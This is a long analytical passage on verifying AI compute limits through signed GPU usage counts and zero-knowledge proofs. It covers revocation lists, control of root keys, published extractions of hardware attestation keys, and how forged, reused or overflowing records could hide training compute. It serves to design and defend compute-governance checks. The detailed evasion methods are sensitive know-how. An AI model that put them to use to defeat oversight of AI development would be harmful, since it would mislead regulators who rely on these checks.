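The manufacturer could sign two different revocation lists for the same day, and both signatures would be valid. Nvidia could leave chip 42 off the list it gives to the regulator of a developer it favors, but include it on the list it gives everyone else. It could also revoke a rival's chips only on the list it gives the rival's verifier.

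A public log makes this much harder to hide. The log is a Merkle tree to which its operator can only add entries, and each entry is the hash of one edition of the list. The operator signs the root after each addition. Anyone with an older root can ask for a short proof that the new tree still contains all the old entries, and observers in different countries can compare the roots they received. Web browsers already rely on such logs for website certificates, under the name Certificate Transparency. With daily lists, the path proving that an edition is in the log would be only 12 hashes long after ten years. Because the list is public, the verifier can check that path with ordinary software, and the log adds no work to the circuit.

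The verifier must also decide which edition of the revocation list a proof has to use. If the quarter ends on 31 March, for example, the verifier could require the 14 April edition and set a deadline of 28 April for the proof. Proving takes less than two weeks, but the extra time lets the owner fix errors.

A later list would catch more stolen keys. Suppose someone extracts a key on day t of a 90-day quarter, the manufacturer revokes it d days later, and the verifier uses the list from g days after the end of the quarter. The list contains the key if

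t + d ≤ 90 + g.

If the verifier waits g = 14 days after the quarter ends and a key is revoked d = 60 days after extraction, the list catches keys extracted in the first 44 days, about half of the quarter. If d is above 104, it catches none. Waiting 90 days instead of 14 would catch every key revoked within 90 days of its extraction, but the verifier would not learn about a possible violation until three months after the quarter ended, which is a serious drawback for a rule meant to stop a training run in progress.

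### When the revocation comes after the proof

The deadline does not help if the manufacturer discovers the theft late:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 January | The owner extracts the device key from one of its chips, number 42 |
| 31 March | The quarter ends, and the owner signs a false count with the extracted key |
| 14 April | The manufacturer publishes the list for the quarter, without chip 42 |
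| 28 April | The verifier accepts the owner's proof |
| 10 June | The manufacturer learns of the theft and revokes chip 42 |

The manufacturer took 141 days to revoke the key. The April proof is still mathematically correct, because none of its hidden keys was on the April list. In June the verifier can't find out whether chip 42 was in the proof, because the proof hides every key. Even the manufacturer can't tell, although it knows which key it revoked. If the verifier holds April proofs from thirty developers, it has to doubt all of them.

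The owner can allow a later check by committing to its records in April. It builds a Merkle tree with one leaf per chip, and the April proof outputs the root. Each leaf contains the chip's certificate identifiers, its count and a random number that hides them. After 10 June, the verifier sends the owner the new revocation list, and the owner proves that no chip under the April root is on it.

This second proof takes little compute because the April proof already checked the signatures. By the earlier estimates, 20,000 lookups take 4 × 10^9 cycles and rebuilding the April tree takes 4 × 10^8. Together they take about 1.4% of the cycles needed to check one quarter's signatures.

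An owner with a revoked chip cannot complete that proof, even if it is innocent and someone else stole the key. A better version would let the owner choose, for each chip, between proving that the chip is not on the new list and replacing its count with the cap C, the most it could have done. The circuit would then check that the corrected total is still below the limit. For chip 42, this would add at most 7.8 × 10^21 operations, or 0.008% of the limit, so most honest owners would still pass. (In a proof that the total is above a limit, the circuit would replace the count with zero.)

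The correction also protects the owner's privacy. With the strict version, whoever controls the list could add a single chip, ask every owner for a new proof, and identify the chip's owner by seeing who fails. With the correction, that owner still passes unless its total was already very close to the limit.

The verifier has to decide how far back to recheck proofs. If a key was extracted on 20 January, records forged with it can appear only in proofs accepted from that date on, including proofs that cover the previous quarter. But usually only the thief knows the extraction date, and the manufacturer's estimate may be later than the true date. It would be safer to recheck every proof from a fixed period, such as five years, that could include the chip.

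There are 20 quarterly proofs in five years. If the owner rechecked each one separately, that would take 28% as much work as a quarter's signature checks. If the fleet stayed the same, a program could look up each chip once and apply the answer to all 20 quarters, which would take about 4%. The latest revocation list is enough for this because it contains all the earlier entries except holds that the manufacturer has lifted.

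The owner must keep the counts and random numbers for five years, which takes perhaps a few megabytes per quarter. The verifier must treat lost data as a failed recheck, because otherwise a cheating owner could delete the files. The verifier should also call each acceptance provisional until those five years end, so that a failed recheck has legal consequences.

The tags that Manimaran and colleagues propose would let the verifier recheck old proofs even if the owner refused to cooperate or no longer existed. In June, for example, the manufacturer could publish the tag that chip 42 would have produced for the first quarter, and the verifier could search the April proof for it. But the tags also expose every chip to the manufacturer, so whether to use them depends on whether the owners' concern about that exposure outweighs the verifier's concern about missing data.

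### Revoking a chip, a firmware version or a whole model

A revocation can apply to one GPU or to every GPU of a model, and the broader ones hit many honest owners.

| What the manufacturer revokes | Which chips fail | What an honest owner has to do |
|---|---|---|
| One device identity certificate | One | Replace the chip |
| One firmware version | Every chip that runs it | Update and enrol the new attestation keys |
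| One provisioning certificate | Every chip certified with that key | Get new certificates for the same device keys |
| One model certificate | Every chip of that model | Get new certificates, or replace the fleet if the silicon is at fault |

Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* advises users to stop using the device or software and replace it if a certificate in the GPU's chain has been revoked. If Nvidia has revoked a driver or VBIOS (the GPU's start-up firmware), the guide advises switching to a version it has not revoked.

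Replacing one chip out of 20,000 hardly matters to the owner, but the number of revoked chips matters more for the proof. If an honest owner runs its fleet at 60% of peak, the total is 9.3 × 10^25 operations. Each revoked chip that the circuit counts at the cap adds 3.1 × 10^21 operations, so the owner can absorb about 2,150 revocations before the total passes 10^26. If Nvidia revoked the whole chip model, the circuit would count 1.56 × 10^26 operations, and the owner could not show compliance even if every chip had been switched off.

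Firmware revocations are easier to recover from because an update changes the attestation key. A thief who stole the old key through a firmware flaw cannot sign with the new one. If the thief has the chip's fused secret, an update does not help, and Nvidia would have to revoke the device itself.

The old firmware version also has to stay out of use. Nvidia does not support downgrading H100 server board firmware from version 1.8.0 to 1.7.1 or earlier. If the hardware blocks such downgrades, software alone cannot make the chip recreate its old key.

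Records that the flawed firmware signed earlier in the quarter are harder to handle. Rejecting them would penalize every owner that ran the approved version, but accepting them would let a thief sign false records and date them before the flaw became known. Owners could commit to their records every week, so that nobody could forge records for past weeks once the flaw was announced. This would not protect against someone who knew about the flaw before Nvidia did.

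Rules about versions can also fail genuine chips. Nvidia repairs some GPUs of the H100's generation by permanently switching off faulty memory channels. The repair changes the hardware measurements that attestation checks, and an advisory warns of attestation failures with an early series of the r550 drivers. Nvidia says these failures are not a security vulnerability. In a compute proof, records from repaired chips could stop passing, and the owner would have to reveal which chips they are to explain the failure to the verifier.

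A stolen provisioning key affects more chips, but most owners could keep their hardware. Microsoft's registry for internet-connected devices offers a similar choice. Revoking a single device does not affect the others, while revoking a policy replaces the issuing certificate and affects every device certificate issued under it. Microsoft recommends revoking the policy when the problem involves the whole certificate path, such as a suspected theft of the issuing key. Devices can then get new certificates.

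Nvidia could do the same for GPUs, because a thief with the provisioning key does not have the keys inside the chips. Nvidia would sign new certificates for the public keys in its production records, which would not include the thief's fake chips. The owner supplies the certificates to the proof, so nobody would have to write the new ones into the GPUs. Using many provisioning keys, as Nvidia does for its switch trays, also limits how many chips one stolen key affects.

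The manufacturer has a reason to avoid broad revocations, because they anger customers and may require it to replace their hardware. The verifier would rather revoke too many chips than too few. This conflict exists even if the manufacturer is honest, and it gets worse if a government can influence the manufacturer.

### Who should control the root and the list?

The holder of the root key can certify fake chips. A party that controls the revocation list can revoke a rival's chips, which would leave the rival unable to prove compliance and make it look like a violator. That party can also leave a stolen key off the list so that a domestic developer can go on using it.

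A public log helps against only one of these abuses, false revocation. A developer knows its chips' serial numbers, so it would see the false revocation, complain, and invite inspectors to examine the chip. Nobody outside would notice a missing entry or a certificate for a fake chip.

The manufacturer's root has strong practical advantages. Nvidia has already put certified keys in its GPUs and has the production records that link those keys to chips. Other arrangements depend on the manufacturer's root at least once, since even an operator that issues its own certificates under the Open Compute Project's draft must first check the vendor's. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to revoke compromised keys, since cloud customers pay for confidential computing on the assumption that attestation works.

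Rival states may not find this reassuring. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call proprietary silicon from a handful of vendors "a liability for international verification", because trust cannot rest on one firm's supply chain. The United States has legal power over Nvidia, and a Chinese developer would have to accept that Nvidia could invalidate its proofs. Nvidia's software licence also covers the status service (Nvidia, 2026), so a treaty body would depend on a contract that Nvidia can revise.

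States could avoid some of this dependence by inspecting each chip and issuing their own certificates. They would then need their own revocation list, and the main question would be how many states must agree before a chip goes on it.

If n states share control and t of them must sign a revocation, any t states can together revoke a chip falsely, and any n − t + 1 can block a genuine revocation. With five states and t = 3, either abuse takes three states. For two rival states there is no good value of t, because if one signature is enough, each can revoke the other's chips, and if both must sign, each can block the revocation of its own. They would have to bring in other states or agree on rules of evidence.

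Anyone who has extracted a device key can prove it by signing a statement with that key saying that it is compromised, provided that the chip itself never signs such statements. Every state could then accept the key's entry on the revocation list without a vote and without trusting whoever submitted it. However, an owner that extracted its own chip's key would never come forward, and a state that learned of the extraction from a spy might have no copy of the key to sign with. For such cases, the states could allow one member to place a chip on hold for a month, after which the hold would lapse unless a majority confirmed it. Counting the chip at the cap during the hold would limit the harm of a false accusation, as long as each state could place only a few chips on hold at once.

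Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues prefer to avoid trusting the accelerator. In the strongest version of their design, an auditor installs its own devices on the network cables between servers. The devices hash the traffic, and the developer later proves that its declared training run would have produced that traffic. This version doesn't rely on a device key in the GPU that could be extracted or revoked. The researchers estimate that a proof of concept would take about 36 months. Open hardware would also reduce dependence on vendors, but they expect it to take longer than custom silicon because states would have to agree on the design.

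Unlike the threshold proof, the network design checks that a declared run happened as described. It targets conventional pre-training first and leaves reinforcement learning and traffic inside a server for later, whereas a sum of signed counts covers everything the chips did, whatever the workload. The network design also requires the developer to let an auditor's device handle all the traffic between its servers, which many developers would resist more than a certificate from Nvidia.

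The easier version of the design replaces the auditor's devices with network cards that attest to their own firmware. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider it more vulnerable to firmware and supply-chain attacks, and suitable mainly for early adopters. Nvidia's BlueField-3 is a network processor of this general kind, and its certificates chain to an Nvidia root certificate. States that chose the BlueField-3 to avoid depending on Nvidia's GPU keys would still need the same agreement about who may revoke a key.

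## How have hardware attestation keys been extracted, and what did vendors do?

A revocation list can include only stolen keys that somebody has reported, so the verifier also needs to know how easily a chip's owner could extract its key. Since 2018, researchers have repeatedly extracted attestation keys from Intel's and AMD's processors, and by 2025 the equipment cost less than $1,000. As far as published sources show, nobody has extracted a device key from an AI accelerator.

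Academic researchers publish their key extractions, usually after telling the manufacturer, but a chip owner who extracted a key to get around a compute limit would tell nobody. The published cases therefore show what is possible and roughly what it costs, but not how often keys are extracted.

### Intel's processors in 2018 and 2020

In 2018, researchers recovered an attestation key from Intel's SGX using Foreshadow, an attack that required only software running on the same machine. Intel released patches and microcode updates (changes to the low-level code inside the processor) and designed new processors to close leaks of this kind.

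Two years later, van Schaik, Kwong and Genkin (*SGAxe*) extracted a key from the quoting enclave of a machine with every published countermeasure installed. They controlled the operating system but did not tamper with the hardware. With the key, they could pass off an unprotected program as one running on genuine SGX hardware.

Researchers told Intel about the underlying leak in October 2019, and Intel scheduled the fix for 9 June 2020. In the roughly eight months between, an owner who found the same flaw could have extracted keys from machines that counted as fully up to date. After the update, a verifier can reject keys that Intel certified for an earlier patch level.

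Van Schaik and colleagues also found that one stolen key could do far more damage in the anonymous mode of Intel's group signatures (EPID), where the thief could sign for a group of millions of processors. A zero-knowledge proof hides its signers too, and the ban on using a key twice prevents anyone from impersonating a whole fleet of chips with one stolen key.

### AMD's processors from 2019 to 2026

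AMD's server chips resemble the H100 more closely than Intel's do. A small security processor inside the chip signs the reports with a key derived from a secret stored in fuses. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes three rounds of attack and repair.

In 2019, researchers installed old firmware with a known weakness on an AMD chip and extracted the chip's key. The key was the same for every firmware version, so they could forge a report for any version. AMD then redesigned the scheme. Its newer chips repeatedly hash a secret fused into the chip to get a separate key for each version, and old firmware can't compute the keys of later versions.

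In 2021, two of the same researchers, working with others, extracted keys from three generations of AMD processors, including the first generation to use the new scheme. They disturbed the power supply while the chip was starting, which let them load their own firmware under the highest possible version number. Keeping the firmware up to date did not prevent the attack, because the attackers replaced the firmware. However, they had to open the server, and AMD's threat model excludes physical attacks.

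Shen and Qin then extracted the fused secret from the same generation, called Milan, using software alone. They needed administrator access and the ability to rewrite the server's firmware, both of which an owner has. They started from a flaw that AMD had mentioned in a 2021 bulletin without technical details. The flaw is in code that AMD cannot change after manufacturing, so an owner can reinstall old firmware and exploit it. Anyone with the secret can forge reports for every firmware version, so a verifier can't prevent forgery by requiring the latest one.

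AMD acknowledged the first stage of the attack, asked the researchers not to publish until 12 May 2026, and issued a security brief. An internal AMD expert saw no need to act on the second stage, which extracts the secret. The expert's reason was that it depends on the first stage, which uses a vulnerability AMD had already disclosed. The researchers have published code for the complete attack.

One suggested fix is to derive the key from the firmware's content as well as its version number, as the H100 does for its attestation key. This would stop one of the two extraction methods but not the other, which recovers the fused secret directly.

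### Cheap physical attacks in 2025

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that used an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and its memory modules. The attackers needed physical access to the server and control of its software.

The first two attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. According to The Hacker News (2025), Battering RAM accessed SGX's protected memory with equipment costing less than $50, and WireTap's equipment cost about $1,000. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that the WireTap team extracted a machine's attestation key within 45 minutes.

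*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) extended the method to newer servers with DDR5 memory. The researchers attacked SGX and TDX, Intel's technology for protecting whole virtual machines, on a system that Intel's attestation rated "UpToDate". They extracted the system's Provisioning Certification Key, which let them certify their own attestation keys and sign any report they liked.

The attack equipment cost under $1,000, compared with about $170,000 in earlier work, and used second-hand parts that a hobbyist could assemble. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, reports an extraction time of about 15 minutes. Chuang and colleagues recovered signing keys from software inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest servers, but did not recover the chip's own attestation key.

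Intel and AMD both declined to treat these attacks as flaws in their products. Intel said that WireTap and Battering RAM could be used against SGX attestation keys, but that its memory encryption was never meant to stop attackers with physical access. It did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Intel kept that position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations, for the same reason. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update could not change the memory encryption in existing processors.

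This position makes sense for a cloud customer, who can choose a provider with good guards and locked server rooms. It gives a verifier almost no protection from a chip owner, because the owner employs the guards. The Ritual engineer argues that attaching equipment to a working server in a large data centre involves several people, any of whom might talk, and this applies to owners too. A developer's managers could easily arrange the access, but they would have to trust their staff to keep the secret.

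Intel's advice to users is also hard to apply to a hidden fleet. Intel suggests that platform owners show which machines they control by identifying their platform certificates during attestation. A zero-knowledge proof hides those certificates, so the circuit would have to compare them with a registry instead.

Neither company's statement on TEE.fail mentions revoking the extracted keys. On Android, Google can add a compromised phone's attestation key to a revocation list, according to *Aegon* (2026), a proposal for receipts signed by phones. New receipts from that phone then fail, but those a verifier has already accepted remain valid. Enforcing a compute limit, by contrast, would require rechecking old proofs.

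### False reports from genuine keys

Two attacks disclosed in 2026 produced false attestations without extracting a key. ETH Zurich researchers developed the first, Fabricked. The Tom's Hardware article *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes it as a software-only attack on AMD servers that succeeded every time. AMD accepted this one as a vulnerability, gave it a CVE number and listed firmware updates for three processor generations.

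The second attack, DDRop, requires only brief physical access and an interposer that costs under $200 (The Hacker News, *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026). On an up-to-date Intel system, the researchers overwrote the measurement that a virtual machine uses to prove that it started in a trusted state, and the processor then attested to a machine the attacker controlled. The researchers have released the board design and code. Intel and AMD again placed the attack outside their threat models, and SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* notes that no simple software patch is possible.

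For usage records, the equivalent would be an owner who changes the count before the chip signs it. The signature would be genuine and the key would never have left the chip, so there would be no reason to add the key to the revocation list.

### Has anyone extracted a key from an AI accelerator?

The lack of a published key extraction from an AI accelerator is weak evidence that accelerators are safe, because researchers have had much less time to study the H100's attestation than SGX's. A compute limit would also give owners a new reason to try to extract the keys.

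The 2025 attacks do not apply directly to an H100, because their interposers sit between a processor and its removable memory modules, and an H100's memory is in the same package as the GPU. Attacks on the security processor and its fuses, like those on AMD's chips, are a more likely way to extract its keys.

The nearest case so far involves the CMP 170HX, a cryptocurrency-mining card that Nvidia built from the same silicon as its A100 accelerator, with much of the memory and computing power switched off. TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* reports that a researcher named Kate restored the disabled memory and computing units by disturbing the chip's power supply during startup and writing to fuses that Nvidia had meant to lock. She needed physical access to the cards, and each took 1 to 48 hours to unlock. She told Nvidia before publishing. Nvidia has not commented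 publicly, and it can do little about cards already sold because the flaw is in the silicon.

Kate did not report extracting a device key, and an attacker who can write fuses cannot necessarily read secrets. But Shen and Qin were able to extract AMD's secret because its fuses were also poorly protected against writes. The A100 is a generation older than the H100, and nobody has shown that the H100 has the same weakness.

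*GPUBreach* (2026) describes an attack in which one program recovered secret keys that another program was using on the same workstation GPU. It succeeded in 44 of 1,000 attempts. The stolen keys were in ordinary GPU memory, and the attack did not recover the identity key in the chip's fuses. However, a usage count held in ordinary GPU memory before signing could be exposed to the same kind of access.

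### Which failures affect signed usage records?

SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* quotes Chuang and colleagues as saying that their TEE.fail attack "also breaks GPU attestation", which it does without extracting a key from a GPU. In Nvidia's confidential computing, a protected virtual machine on the CPU checks the GPU and passes the result to the customer. The researchers forged the CPU's attestation with an extracted Intel key, then presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer. The customer would see a valid GPU attestation while the work ran without protection.

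An extracted CPU key would let someone forge records that a CPU signs, but not records that a GPU signs. Having the CPU sign is tempting because no accelerator signs its own counts yet. A protected program on the server's CPU could read the GPUs' debugging counters and sign a total. An H100 server typically holds eight GPUs, so one extracted CPU key would then be enough to forge the counts for all eight.

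Presenting a borrowed GPU attestation works the same way as submitting usage records from another company's idle GPUs. Better key handling would prevent neither, because neither the attestation nor the records show who controls the chip.

Researchers have found the same gap elsewhere in confidential computing. In 2026, a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation to the network connection it was meant to protect. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*, none of them stopped an attacker from showing the client a genuine server's attestation while sending the client's data to another machine. The problem affects systems in use, including Meta's private AI processing for WhatsApp.

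Intel is working on a response for its processors called Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which a data centre operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. If the operator resets the processor after a suspected theft, the processor's identifier changes and the old endorsement no longer applies. The Ritual engineer says that the feature is optional and that its tools have not yet shipped. To enforce a compute limit, someone other than the owner would have to confirm the endorsement.

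The third failure is the theft of a manufacturer's own signing key. In 2022, attackers stole a reported terabyte of data from Nvidia, including two certificates used to sign drivers. Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware* describes malware that soon carried Nvidia's signature. The certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018, but Windows still accepted them for some drivers. Blocking them completely risked disabling legitimate older drivers.

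Those certificates came from VeriSign and had nothing to do with chip identity, so nobody could use them to forge a usage record. The theft still shows that attackers have taken signing keys from Nvidia. Nvidia probably protects its provisioning keys better than expired driver certificates, but stealing a provisioning key would be far worse than extracting a device key, because the thief could certify fake chips.

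The Ritual engineer suspects that Intel and AMD keep the root secrets of the processors they sell. If so, a government might not need to steal individual chips' keys, because it could legally compel the companies to hand them over. The engineer calls this speculative. Under a treaty, the manufacturer would need to show that it deletes such secrets, which outsiders would find hard to verify.

### What does each further key cost?

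The first key extraction from a new kind of chip is mostly research, which doesn't have to be repeated for the next chip of the same model. Shen and Qin had to reverse-engineer AMD's firmware to work out what a brief security notice meant. Chuang and colleagues had to work out how Intel's processors spread data across memory modules and build equipment that could read it.

An attacker can use published code to repeat the extraction on a Milan server without special equipment. For TEE.fail, the attacker can reuse the same $1,000 setup, so each further key takes mainly time and labour. Research help is also getting cheaper. Kate says that OpenAI's AI model GPT-6 Astra designed her circuit board for the attack on the mining card.

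The table shows how long it would take to process 1,000 devices (5% of the example fleet) around the clock. The times come from attacks on other hardware, so they show only how much the time per chip matters.

| Time per device | Source of the time | One setup | Ten setups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | TEE.fail | 10 days | 1 day |
| 45 minutes | WireTap | 31 days | 3 days |
| 1 hour | Mining card, fastest case | 42 days | 4 days |
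| 48 hours | Mining card, slowest case | 5.5 years | 200 days |

An owner could easily fit the quicker attacks into a 90-day quarter. With ten setups, the slowest would take more than two quarters, and each chip would be out of service for two days. An analyst quoted by TechRadar similarly calls one unlocked card a hack but says ten repeatable ones would be infrastructure.

Extracting a key costs much more if it destroys the chip, which Gu and colleagues expect would happen in an attack that opens the H100's package. TechRadar puts the price of an A100 near $20,000, so extracting 1,000 keys this way would destroy about $20 million of hardware, on top of research costs. A large developer might accept that cost, but it would also have to explain the missing chips to any inspector who counted them.

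## How much can one stolen key distort a compute total?

Whether an owner would bother to extract keys depends on how much it gains from each one. When a system protects a shared secret, one key can be enough to obtain it. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the WireTap researchers used a forged attestation to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain for confidential programs, and received the network's secret seed. Petrie and Aarne note that stealing sensitive data may take a single compromised device, while evading a licensing restriction on AI chips may take thousands or millions.

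A compute total is a sum, so one false record changes it only by the amount of that record's error. If the circuit enforces all the conditions, one stolen device key can hide at most one chip's work for the quarter, which is 7.8 × 10^21 operations, or 0.008% of the 10^26 limit. If the circuit omits either the reuse check or the cap, the same key can make the whole total meaningless. No published work appears to have calculated these amounts, so the figures in this section are original calculations based on the six conditions and the example fleet of 20,000 chips.

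### With every check in place

Suppose the verifier has a fixed list of chips, and the circuit includes each chip once and caps its operation count at C. A thief with one chip's key can sign any count from 0 to C for that chip. If the chip really did x operations, the false record lowers the total by at most x or raises it by at most C − x. Neither change can exceed C, so k stolen keys can shift the total by at most k × C.

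If a verifier accepts a proof that the total is below L and believes that the owner holds at most k extracted keys, it can therefore conclude that the true total is below L + k × C. With ten extracted keys and a limit of 10^26, the true total is below 1.0008 × 10^26. One chip at peak speed would need about 3,200 years to do 10^26 operations, so nobody can hide a forbidden run with a single key.

To hide the example fleet's excess of 8.9 × 10^24 operations, the owner could sign counts of zero for some of its chips. Each false zero lowers the total by the average chip's count of 5.4 × 10^21 operations, so the owner would need 1,629 forged records (8.1% of the fleet), each signed with a different extracted key.

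The owner needs fewer keys if it gives the most work to the chips whose keys it holds. If those chips ran at peak speed all quarter, 1,140 keys would be enough. Dividing work unevenly is easier with many separate jobs than with one large training run, in which chips wait for each other and so work at roughly the same pace.

| Fleet | True total | Limit | Keys needed, average chips | Share of fleet | Keys needed, chips at peak speed |
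|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 chips | 1.09 × 10^26 | 10^26 | 1,629 | 8.1% | 1,140 |
| 20,000 chips | 1.09 × 10^26 | 10^25 | 18,163 | 91% | 12,714 |
| 20,000 chips, 1% over | 1.01 × 10^26 | 10^26 | 199 | 1% | 129 |
| 2,000 chips | 1.09 × 10^25 | 10^25 | 163 | 8.1% | 114 |

For average chips, the share of the fleet that the owner must compromise is 1 − L/T, where L is the permitted total and T is the true total. An owner that did eleven times the permitted amount would need the keys of about 91% of its chips. An owner only 1% over would need about 1% of them, so the cap protects least against small violations.

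The number of keys matters as well as the share, because each extraction takes time. At WireTap's 45 minutes per machine, one set of equipment would take 51 days to extract 1,629 keys but only 5 days to extract the 163 that the smaller fleet needs. The owner can also reuse the keys every quarter. If it hid 8.9 × 10^24 operations each time, it would hide 1.06 × 10^26 in three years, more than a whole quarter's limit.

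An owner could sometimes get the same result more easily without extracting keys, by reporting a busy chip as lost, continuing to run it, and submitting one record fewer. Petrie and Aarne expect that a company facing random inspections would tamper with only a few devices, which it could plausibly report as "lost" or otherwise unavailable. A few dozen missing chips out of 20,000 might not attract attention, but 1,629 would.

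Secrecy also gets harder as the number grows. Petrie and Aarne think a company would involve only a few trusted employees because of the risk of whistleblowers, although they point out that dozens of people took part in Volkswagen's emissions fraud. A state could assign hundreds of specialists to the task.

### Without a check against reuse

If the circuit does not check for repeated keys, one stolen key is enough to hide any amount of the fleet's compute. The owner can replace the records of 1,629 busy chips with 1,629 records that show a count of zero, all signed with the stolen key. The verifier still receives a proof over 20,000 records. The owner could even sign all 20,000 records with that key and prove that the fleet did nothing all quarter, so a limit of 10^25 would be no harder to evade than one of 10^26.

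The owner could also do this without a stolen key, by copying an idle chip's honest record. A circuit could prevent this by rejecting identical records, but a thief could still use a stolen key to sign records with different counts, from 0 up to 1,628. Together these records add 1.3 million operations, which one chip does in about a nanosecond. The circuit therefore has to compare keys. Comparing signatures would not be enough, because one ECDSA key can produce many valid signatures for the same record.

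The circuit has to compare device identity keys. A thief could use one stolen identity key to certify 1,629 different attestation keys, and a circuit that compared only attestation keys would accept them all as separate chips.

Petrie and Aarne describe a double-counting problem that makes a total too high. In their design, chips pass their operation counts along with their results. Suppose one chip does 2,000 operations and sends the result to another, which does 1,000 more and sends it back with a count of 3,000. If the first chip adds that to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips did only 3,000. They avoid this by keeping a separate count for each source, which takes about 30 megabytes for a million sources. In a threshold proof, by contrast, a repeated record from an idle chip lowers the total because it takes the place of a busy chip's record.

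### Without a cap on each chip

Without a cap on each chip's count, one key can also change the total by any amount. For example, suppose the limit is 100 and the field wraps around at the prime 1,009. Three chips that did 30, 40 and 50 operations have a true total of 120, which is over the limit. If a thief with the third chip's key signs a count of 989 instead of 50, the sum is 1,059, which wraps around to 50 and passes.

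For the example fleet, the owner could sign one count equal to the field's prime minus 9 × 10^24. The total would then be 9.99 × 10^25, just under the limit.

A zkVM program can have the same weakness, because it stores integers in a fixed number of bits. A 64-bit integer holds at most 1.8 × 10^19, which is too small for even an average chip's true count. A 128-bit integer can easily hold the fleet's true total, but if the program does not check for overflow, a thief can sign a count close to 2^128 and make the sum wrap around.

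When the claim is that a total is at least some figure, the thief can use a single record with a count of 10^26 to prove that the fleet did at least that much, without needing to wrap the sum around.

The exact value of the cap matters more for this kind of claim, because each stolen key could add ten times as much to a total if the verifier set C ten times too high. When the claim is that the total is below a limit, the thief signs zero whatever the cap is, so the cap only has to be low enough that the sum of 20,000 counts cannot wrap around.

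### With a stolen provisioning key

The owner could use a stolen provisioning key to replace the records of 1,629 busy chips with records from 1,629 invented ones. Every key would be different and every count would be within the cap, so the proof would pass until Nvidia revoked the provisioner's certificate.

The verifier needs a list of real chips that does not rely on the certificates alone, such as one made by inspectors who have seen the chips. Knowing how many chips the owner has does not help here, because the number of records is correct. An enrolment list that the owner maintains does not help either, because it accepts any key with a valid certificate chain. Petrie and colleagues expect that an international body would have to keep a register of all powerful AI chips and monitor the factories that make them.

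Blockchain networks that relied on Intel's attestation have already had to add such lists. The TEE.fail researchers forged a report with nonsensical measurements, and it passed Intel's standard verification at the highest trust level. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* found that every network that published a response either already restricted who could join or started to do so. *SGX threat models*, a post on the Polkadot blockchain's forum, recommends accepting signatures only from whitelisted processors with known owners.

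A whitelist would keep out invented chips and keys stolen from strangers. It would protect less against a chip owner who is subject to a compute limit, because the verifier already knows the owner and the owner's chips belong on the list.

The verifier can also compare the total with evidence that does not depend on any key. Baker and colleagues suggest counting chip-hours with electricity meters on the power units that supply each server. Meters would reveal a busy fleet that its owner had reported as idle. They would be less useful for catching an owner that underreported its work by 8%, because the power a chip draws per operation varies with the workload.

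### Claims below a limit and claims above one

An owner might need to prove that a compute total is above a stated figure, for example to show that declared, harmless work used nearly all of its chips' capacity. In that case, a thief would want to raise the counts instead of lowering them.

| | Total below a limit | Total above a figure |
|---|---|---|
| False count the owner would sign | 0 | C |
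| Change per key from the owner's average chip | 5.4 × 10^21 | 2.3 × 10^21 |
| Keys needed to change the total by 8.9 × 10^24 | 1,629 | 3,800 |
| How the list of chips can mislead the verifier | Leaves out busy chips | Includes chips the owner does not have |

At 70% utilisation, each chip has less unused capacity to claim than work to hide, so the owner needs more of its own keys to overstate the total than to understate it by the same amount. With keys from chips outside the fleet, the owner can add the full C for each one and needs only 1,140. To prevent overstatement, the verifier therefore has to make sure that the owner does not add chips, whereas for a claim that the total is below a limit, it has to make sure that the owner does not omit any.

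In the receipt scheme of Petrie and colleagues, the hardware can also confirm that a chip was idle, so that the receipts account for the data centre's full capacity. A thief with an extracted key could sign a false receipt for harmless work or idleness to hide what the chip was really doing.

A secret run of 10^25 operations would keep about 1,286 of the example's chips busy at peak speed for the whole quarter. If the verifier required receipts for 95% of capacity, the owner could leave the work of 1,000 chips unexplained but would need forged receipts for 287 more.

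A wrong assumption about chip efficiency can distort the compute total more than stolen keys can. Baker and colleagues warn that a prover could gain unaccounted-for compute by using its chips more efficiently than the verifier assumes. If the verifier assumed 50% of peak and the fleet reached 70%, the verifier would miss 3.1 × 10^25 operations. An owner would need more than 5,700 forged records to hide that much in the threshold proof. A signed count of operations avoids this problem because the verifier does not have to estimate efficiency.

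### A flaw shared by a whole product line

The bound of k × C is useful only if the verifier can limit k. It is reasonable to assume a limit when the owner has to work on each chip separately. But if every chip of a model has the same flaw and software can exploit it, the owner can extract 20,000 keys almost as easily as one.

Shen and Qin's attack on AMD's Milan processors is of this kind. If an H100 had a similar flaw, the example owner could give every chip a false count and prove a total of zero. The proof would satisfy all six conditions, including the cap and the ban on reuse. The verifier could conclude only that the fleet performed at most 1.56 × 10^26 operations, its physical maximum, which is over the limit.

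According to Petrie and Aarne, a state that found a weakness in the logic of its chips' monitoring hardware could develop a method that works across its whole fleet. They say the scale of physical attacks would depend on the success rate, the available equipment, and the time and money needed per chip. The 1,629 keys in the example are therefore a serious obstacle to an owner that needs hours of laboratory work per chip, but hardly any to one with a program that works on every chip.

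A shared flaw in the usage counter would have the same effect without anyone extracting a key, because the owner could make every chip sign a false count.

A single extracted key makes only one developer's total slightly wrong. If a flaw affects a whole chip model, however, the verifier has to doubt every proof from every owner of that model, even if only one of them knew how to exploit it.

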